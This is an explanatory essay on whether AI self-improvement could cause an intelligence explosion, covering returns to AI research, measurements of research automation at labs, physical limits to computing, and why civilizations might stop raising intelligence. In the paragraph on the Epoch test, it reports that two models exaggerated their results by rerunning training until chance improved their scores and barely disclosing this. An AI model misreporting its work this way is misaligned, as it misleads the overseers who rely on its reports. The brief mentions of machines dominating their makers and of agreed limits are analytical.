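The key assumption behind the intelligence explosion is what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, the thesis is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation of machines takes a year to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent, growth is exponential and *r* is 1. If more intelligent machines also work proportionally faster, each generation is shorter than the last and *r* is 2.

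Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much depends on the threshold. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average just below 1, it would have died out. The reactor is only an analogy, but Yudkowsky thinks machines could be well above the threshold. One reason is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been exponentially harder than the one before, the second step should have taken much longer.

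The growth of hominid brains is reasonable evidence against steeply rising difficulty, at least up to the human level, though Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. Average brain volume rose from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 950 and then to 1,450, in two steps of about equal size. But the process of evolution did not improve as brains grew, so the fossils suggest what a fixed amount of effort achieves and leave out the feedback from a machine using its added intelligence to improve itself. If a fixed effort adds equal steps, and a machine's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *r* is about 1. Brain volume is also a poor measure of ability, and selection may have become stronger over time.

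The computer scientist Ed Felten took a more sceptical view in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms had improved exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar, so that a machine's skill as a designer would increase only linearly as its intelligence increased exponentially. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, which would grow roughly as *t* log *t*, where *t* is time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, intelligence would rise about 13-fold, not much more than the tenfold rise it would see at a constant speed.

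Felten acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess. His argument also depends on measuring chess skill in Elo points instead of the odds of winning. The relevant scale for self-improvement is how quickly a machine can find the next improvement, which chess ratings don't measure.

Data on research in general give the sceptics more support. In the model that Ekerdt and Wu use, *r* is 1 + φ if research effort grows in proportion to technology. Bloom and colleagues estimate that φ is about −2 for the American economy, which would make *r* about −1, and technology would grow only as the square root of time. But this estimate is an average across the whole economy, and AI research may be quite different.

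#### Measuring the returns to AI research

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common estimate for AI divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This ratio isn't the same as *r*, but its threshold is also 1. Above 1, each doubling of research inputs more than doubles efficiency, so machines that did all the research could keep speeding up without more chips.

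The result is very sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year while research inputs grow fourfold. The ratio is ln 6/ln 4, or 1.29, which implies an explosion. But if a factor of two in that gain came from using the new methods in larger training runs, efficiency would have grown only threefold with computing held fixed. The ratio would then be 0.79, which implies a slowdown. Davidson accepts that this effect inflates the usual estimates but thinks it is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for computing to grow much. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

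### How much research machines do now

The equation assumes that machines do all the research, which is not yet true. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol invented a method that achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much the new method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

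Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, with little or no mention of this in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data apparently included the human paper did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The test shows that these models could not replace a good researcher on one hard project. It is weaker evidence about *r* because it gives little information about how much faster people can work with a model's help.

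Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, by the measure described in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much faster the research went. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of bottleneck in coding, where the time people needed for review became the main constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

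The best evidence of an overall speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted.

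*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. Progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's acceleration came a year or so later and was about the same size, so it could be the same one-time gain arriving late. This explanation fits the public data well, but METR saw evidence that is not public, and one-time gains would not explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall so much faster in 2026.

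#### Scarce computing for experiments

Even if METR is right, the feedback may be weak. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and faster thinking does not create more chips to train them on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from better methods and more computing, so if computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If ideas and experiments contribute equally to finding better methods, and experiments have not sped up, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of the improvement in methods). Ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

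By this calculation, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles progress, which is a steeply diminishing return. By the same reasoning, if research output depends equally on thinking and computing, and only the thinking grows with *I*, then *r* is 0.5 lower than it would be if both grew. For example, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.7, which would turn the explosion into a slowdown.

Cotra still thinks progress could accelerate very quickly, because the tenfold speed-up comes from today's models and better models may bring a much larger speed-up. Better researchers can also get more from each experiment, such as by testing an idea on a small model first. But small experiments can badly underestimate methods that work best at large scale, as they would have with the transformer. Kaplan stresses the importance of algorithms but calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI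 research. These arguments make an explosion with a fixed stock of chips less likely, but no published evidence shows whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Physical limits

Even if machines kept improving themselves, physics would eventually limit them. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary computer constantly overwrites old results, so it can't avoid releasing this heat.

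Present machines are nowhere near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At full speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase some 250 million bits at that minimum. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings of efficiency, or 36 years if efficiency doubles every two years.

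Under the 2020 scaling law, using this margin of 250,000 times as much computing would reduce the loss by only 46%. Reducing it further would require better algorithms or more energy.

Landauer's limit can also be lowered or, in principle, avoided. It is proportional to temperature, so it would be 100 times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero than at room temperature, though on Earth the refrigerator would use up the energy saved. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle carry out any calculation without erasing information, by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to clear them. Such a machine could use less energy per step than Landauer's minimum, but it would have to run slowly, and nobody has built a useful one.

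The speed of light limits how large a mind can become while still working as a single unit. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, and a chip running at two billion cycles per second completes about 85 million cycles in that time. Parts on opposite sides of a planet-sized machine would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately, like members of a society, and exchange only their conclusions. Light crosses a data centre a kilometre wide in about 3 microseconds, about 13,000 times faster, so today's machines could grow a great deal before distance limited them this much.

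The delay would seem short to a person. Light could make two round trips across a machine as wide as the Earth in a fifth of a second, about the time a person takes to react to a flash. Signals in the fastest human nerves, which travel at roughly 100 metres per second, would need about 35 hours to cross it once.

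## Whether a civilization would stop raising its intelligence

On many tasks the benefits of intelligence flatten. A perfect checkers player cannot improve, and nobody can shorten a route that is already the shortest. It is tempting to conclude that every civilization will eventually have no reason to become more intelligent. The argument needs three premises:

1. The total benefit of intelligence has a ceiling.
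2. The total cost has no ceiling, because each further unit takes at least some minimum amount of energy, time or money.
3. Civilizations weigh benefits against costs, and add intelligence only while it is worth having.

If all three are true, intelligence stops growing at a finite level. Suppose the benefit can never exceed 100 and each unit of intelligence uses resources worth at least 5. A civilization would then never want more than 20 units, because beyond that the resources used would be worth more than the benefit. This holds whatever shape the benefit curve has below its ceiling. However, the ceiling may be so high that a civilization could keep growing for a very long time before it mattered.

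### Are the premises true?

The evidence that benefits hit a ceiling is strongest for single tasks, but greater intelligence also makes new tasks possible. Suppose each kind of task is worth at most 1, and a mind with intelligence *x* can do *x* kinds of task. The total benefit then rises in proportion to *x*, even though the benefit from each task is capped.

*Permanence*, Milan Ćirković's essay on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes a more general reason to expect a ceiling, given by the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov. Lipunov argued that intelligence needs information about the world to work on, so if that information is finite, intelligence is too, and it ends once a civilization has solved every problem. But a few simple rules can raise endless questions. The rules of a programming language fit in a short book, yet Turing proved that no single method can determine,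 for every program, whether it will stop. A civilization that knew all the laws of physics would still have problems to solve, though the answers might not be very useful to it.

Benefits that depend on matter and energy must have a limit if a civilization can reach only a finite amount of either. Physics also supports the second premise, since ordinary computing requires a minimum amount of energy, but the energy needed for a given level of intelligence could fall a long way before reaching any such minimum.

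The third premise treats a civilization as one careful decision-maker. In practice, the people who decide may not bear all the consequences. A company that builds a dangerous machine may keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Some people also value understanding for its own sake and would pay for it even if it had no other use. And nobody can predict far ahead how much benefit more intelligence would bring, so a civilization might stop too early or go too far.

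### Competition between rivals

Dick's warning that a society fails to improve "at its own peril" is about positional value, which can stay high after the absolute benefits have almost levelled off. Suppose two societies start with equal resources, and the more intelligent one increases its resources by 1% relative to the other's in each round of competition. After 1,000 rounds, it has about 21,000 times as much (1.01^1000).

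The lead becomes this large only because each gain builds on the earlier ones. If the leader instead gained a fixed 1% of its starting amount each round while its rival stood still, it would end up with only 11 times as much. If the rival closed half the gap by copying the leader after every round, the lead would settle at about 1%.

Competition can also push both sides beyond the level that would suit them best. Suppose two societies compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined intelligence. If each unit costs 5, a society with *x* units facing a rival with *y* units can expect to gain

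100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − 5*x*

When both have 5 units, neither gains by changing its own level. The table compares this outcome with an agreement to stop at 1 unit.

| Situation | Units of intelligence | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete freely | 5 each | 25 each | 50% each | 25 each |
| Both keep to the limit | 1 each | 5 each | 50% each | 45 each |
| One cheats: the cheater | 3.5 | 17.4 | 78% | 60 |
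| One cheats: the other society | 1 | 5 | 22% | 17 |

In this example, competition leads both societies to stop at a higher level of intelligence, but they still stop because a prize of fixed size justifies only a limited effort. If the price of intelligence halves, however, both societies go to 10 units, spending as much as before for the same chance of winning. If the price kept falling, intelligence would keep increasing, as Dick predicted, but neither society would be better off.

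A contest can also end. With an advantage of 1% per round, the leader has about ten times its rival's resources after 231 rounds, and it may well have won long before the thousandth. After that, it has no rival, so it would need other reasons to spend resources on more intelligence. But a winner may still fear new rivals. Its own members could divide into competing groups, or there could be other civilizations around distant stars. Light from a society 1,000 light-years away shows it as it was 1,000 years ago, so a civilization could never be sure that it was still ahead.

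### Agreed limits

Rivals can also agree to stop. In the table, each society gains 45 instead of 25 if both keep to 1 unit. Either could get 60 by cheating, but if the other found out and abandoned the agreement, the cheater would get 25 instead of 45 in every later contest. An agreement can therefore last if the contest repeats and each side can quickly detect cheating.

The idea of limiting machine intelligence dates back to at least 1966. Dick quotes a book from that year by MacGowan and Ordway, who argued that any society that develops highly intelligent machines must expect them to dominate it. They wrote that the only way to prevent this was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and to periodically destroy the machines or clear their memories.

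On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed more flexible limits. They want AI companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would be relative to human ability and could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

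Altman and Brockman worry that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". They do not argue that more intelligence would bring little benefit. But the danger is a further reason against raising intelligence, and it may grow steeply as machines pull ahead of people. A civilization could therefore have good reason to stop while the next unit of intelligence would still be extremely useful. Their proposal, however, would slow the rise rather than stop it permanently, because the limits would move.

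Any such agreement needs a measure of intelligence that all sides accept, and AI researchers do not have a good one. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 show that two models can predict text about equally well but be very different in capability.

An agreement also has to last. One with a 99.9% chance of surviving each year has only even odds of lasting 693 years, which is very short compared with the ages Dick has in mind. He replies to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature that such objections may lose their force over the long term. This is a good reason to doubt that any one agreement would last forever, but a weaker reason to expect unlimited growth, because rivals could renew a broken agreement if neither had won in the meantime.

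### Falling costs

Even without rivals, a civilization's stopping point moves whenever intelligence becomes cheaper. Suppose benefits follow either of the two curves used earlier to explain the stopping rule, 100 ln *x* or 100(1 − e^(−*x*)), and the price starts at 5 per unit. The price then falls 250,000-fold, roughly the margin between today's chips and Landauer's limit, and stays there.

| Benefit curve | Stopping point before | Stopping point after | Benefit before | Benefit after |
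|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, no ceiling | 20 units | 5 million units | 300 | 1,542 |
| Bounded at 100 | 3.0 units | 15.4 units | 95 | 99.99998 |

Both societies eventually stop raising their intelligence because the price of computing stops falling, although better algorithms could delay this by reducing the number of computing steps a task needs. The first society ends up with about five times its previous benefit, while the second gains almost nothing. Falling costs are therefore a good reason to doubt that growth will stop soon, but they do not make the benefits of growth large.

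### Small gains on long tasks

A small improvement in ability can have a large effect on a task with many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. Setting this equal to one half gives the longest task that a person or machine can complete with even odds:

*t* = ln 0.5/ln *p*

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made up of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is.

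| Success per step | Longest task with even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 steps | 99% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. The next tenfold increase takes only 0.09 points. The length of feasible tasks can therefore keep growing without limit even though accuracy per step cannot exceed 100%.

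This reply works only if longer tasks are worth doing. A society whose longest project had 1,000 steps would gain little from raising its success rate per step above 99.999%. It could also stop too early. Improving from 90% to 99% would still leave it with almost no chance of completing the project, so the improvement might seem useless, even though reaching 99.9% would raise the chance to 37%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. To test how language models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, partly because accuracy fell as the task went on. When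 the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors.

Larger models kept going longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink over the sizes tested. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The experiment supports the view that small differences in reliability matter on long tasks, but also shows that the formula is a poor guide to exactly how long a real system will last.

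Checking can sometimes replace greater ability. If someone who gets 99% of steps right does each step three times and takes the majority answer, their accuracy per step rises to 99.97%, and the longest task they can finish about half the time grows from 69 steps to about 2,300. This requires the mistakes to be independent, and often they are not. Sinha and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model did not bring the same gains as using a larger model.

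### Vallstrom's explanation of the Fermi paradox

If intelligence keeps growing and lets civilizations do ever more, we might expect to see signs of older ones. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked around 1950 where they were. Vallstrom calculates that machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Milky Way in about 500,000 years if they built new probes quickly at each stop. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, yet nobody has found evidence of this. Vallstrom suggests that diminishing returns to intelligence may be the reason.

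Vallstrom defines diminishing returns more strictly than usual. A benefit *f*(*x*) has diminishing returns if, for every whole number *n*, it eventually stays below some constant multiple of the *n*th root of *x*. The logarithm and any bounded benefit meet this definition, but the square root does not, even though each further unit of *x* adds less than the one before.

He modeled this definition on the idea of an intractable problem in computer science. If the benefit is the square root of *x*, a benefit of *y* takes *y*² units, which is a polynomial. If the benefit is ln *x*, it takes e^*y* units, which grows faster than any polynomial.

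Vallstrom then proves that such a benefit still has diminishing returns after a polynomial amount of extra work. Suppose *f* has diminishing returns and *g* grows no faster than *x*^*k*. For any *n*, *f* grows no faster than *x*^(1/(*kn*)), because the definition covers every root. Therefore *g*(*f*(*x*)) grows no faster than the *k*th power of this, which is *x*^(1/*n*). This holds for every *n*, so *g*(*f*(*x*)) also has diminishing returns. For example, the tenth power of ln *x* eventually grows more slowly than any root of *x*.

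The proof is correct, but it is a limited guide to what a civilization would do. First, it describes what happens eventually, which may be too late to matter. For example, the tenth power of ln *x* does not fall permanently behind the tenth root of *x* until *x* is about 10^281. Second, the theorem does not cover benefits that compound. If intelligence *x* makes a society's resources grow at a rate of ln *x* per round, then after *t* rounds they have grown by a factor of e^(*t* ln *x*) = *x*^*t*, so the resources do not have diminishing returns to intelligence even though the growth rate does.

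Vallstrom's explanation of the Fermi paradox also relies on cooperation. A hunter with more than enough food loses little by sharing the last portion with someone who might return the favour later. He argues that societies likewise become more cooperative as they become richer and extra resources matter less to them. An old, rich and cooperative civilization would then need a very good reason to take over a galaxy, and diminishing returns suggest it would not have one.

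Most of Vallstrom's evidence concerns material resources. He cites findings that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and that many rich countries have passed the point where using more resources adds much to wellbeing. He also mentions the decline in research productivity and the difficulty of intractable problems, which fit his definition automatically. The income findings suggest that a civilization might stop wanting more energy or land, but they give little reason to think it would stop wanting better ideas, which might even let it live well on fewer resources. Vallstrom expects superintelligent AI to replace old societies because it would be safer, more efficient and more adaptable. His theory is therefore mainly about why civilizations would stop expanding, not why they would stop becoming more intelligent.

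It also has to apply to nearly every civilization, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed solutions, criticizes explanations that require civilizations across the galaxy to share the same culture. If there were 1,000 civilizations and each independently had a 99% chance of staying home, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Vallstrom replies that civilizations need not share a culture because evolution would push them all towards cooperation. This answers the objection only if the pressure is almost irresistible. Each of the 1,000 civilizations would need a 99.93% chance of staying home to give a 50% chance that none expanded.

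### Losing intelligence

A civilization might also lose some of the intelligence it has. The novelist Karl Schroeder used this idea in *Permanence* (2002), which gave Ćirković's essay its title. In the novel, evolution keeps intelligence, like any other trait, only while it is useful. Thought helps a species deal with new situations, but whatever the species masters becomes instinct, as walking does. Technology is also fragile because it depends on a society that can break down. Over millions of years, species that can survive without tools replace those that need them.

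The bounded curve from the earlier example shows how lower benefits could lead a civilization to reduce its intelligence. With a maximum benefit of 100 and a price of 5, the best level of intelligence is 3.0 units. If technology solves so many problems that the maximum falls to 10, the best level falls to 0.7. At a maximum of 5, intelligence is no longer worth having. But this assumes that solved problems stay solved. If the technology needs repairs or the environment changes, intelligence becomes valuable again.

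Ćirković takes Schroeder's idea seriously but doubts that the decline is inevitable. A civilization could build several layers of safeguards, each taking effect if the previous ones fail. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of failing in any century, and the civilization repairs them at the end of each one. If they fail independently, the chance of all ten failing in a given century is one in 10 billion. Over a million centuries, the chance of this happening is about 0.01%. But a war or a change in values could disable every layer at once, so the real risk might be much higher.

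Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005), in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, go further and call Schroeder's solution "ultimately quite unlikely". They argue that it wrongly assumes future evolution will work as natural selection has worked so far. They draw on a scheme that divides life's history into six stages, from the origin of life to the appearance of technology, and suggest that evolution beyond biology could be a seventh. Machines might then choose what their successors are like instead of leaving it to natural selection. This is a strong objection to the claim that intelligence must disappear, but such machines could also choose to make their successors less intelligent.

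### Dick's principle and machine civilizations

Other writers have tried to extend Dick's principle. In *Exploring an extention of Dick's “intelligence principle”* (2023), the astronomy writer Stephen Webb argues for "a slight extension" in light of recent technology. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* proposes a digital perspective, in which the needs of computing and information processing determine how members of a civilization relate to each other once life reaches a certain level of complexity. Such a civilization would have good reason to want more computing power, but that power would not necessarily improve its thinking.

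*Against the Empire* (2008) accepts Dick's principle but argues that life and intelligence have no built-in tendency to expand. Living things spread because natural selection favoured those that did, and a civilization of machines would lose most of its biological motives. If that is right, it weakens one of Dick's arguments, because machines with no desire to expand may also have little reason to compete.

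Even without those motives, competition could return if machines copied themselves and some copies spread more than others. If only one machine in a million made copies, and its descendants doubled in number every century, they would outnumber all the others after about 2,000 years. Vallstrom points out that growth through space cannot stay exponential, because each newcomer needs room and has to travel past territory that others have already settled. This would slow the takeover, but it could still happen unless the other machines prevented it, and that risk would give them a reason to keep up.
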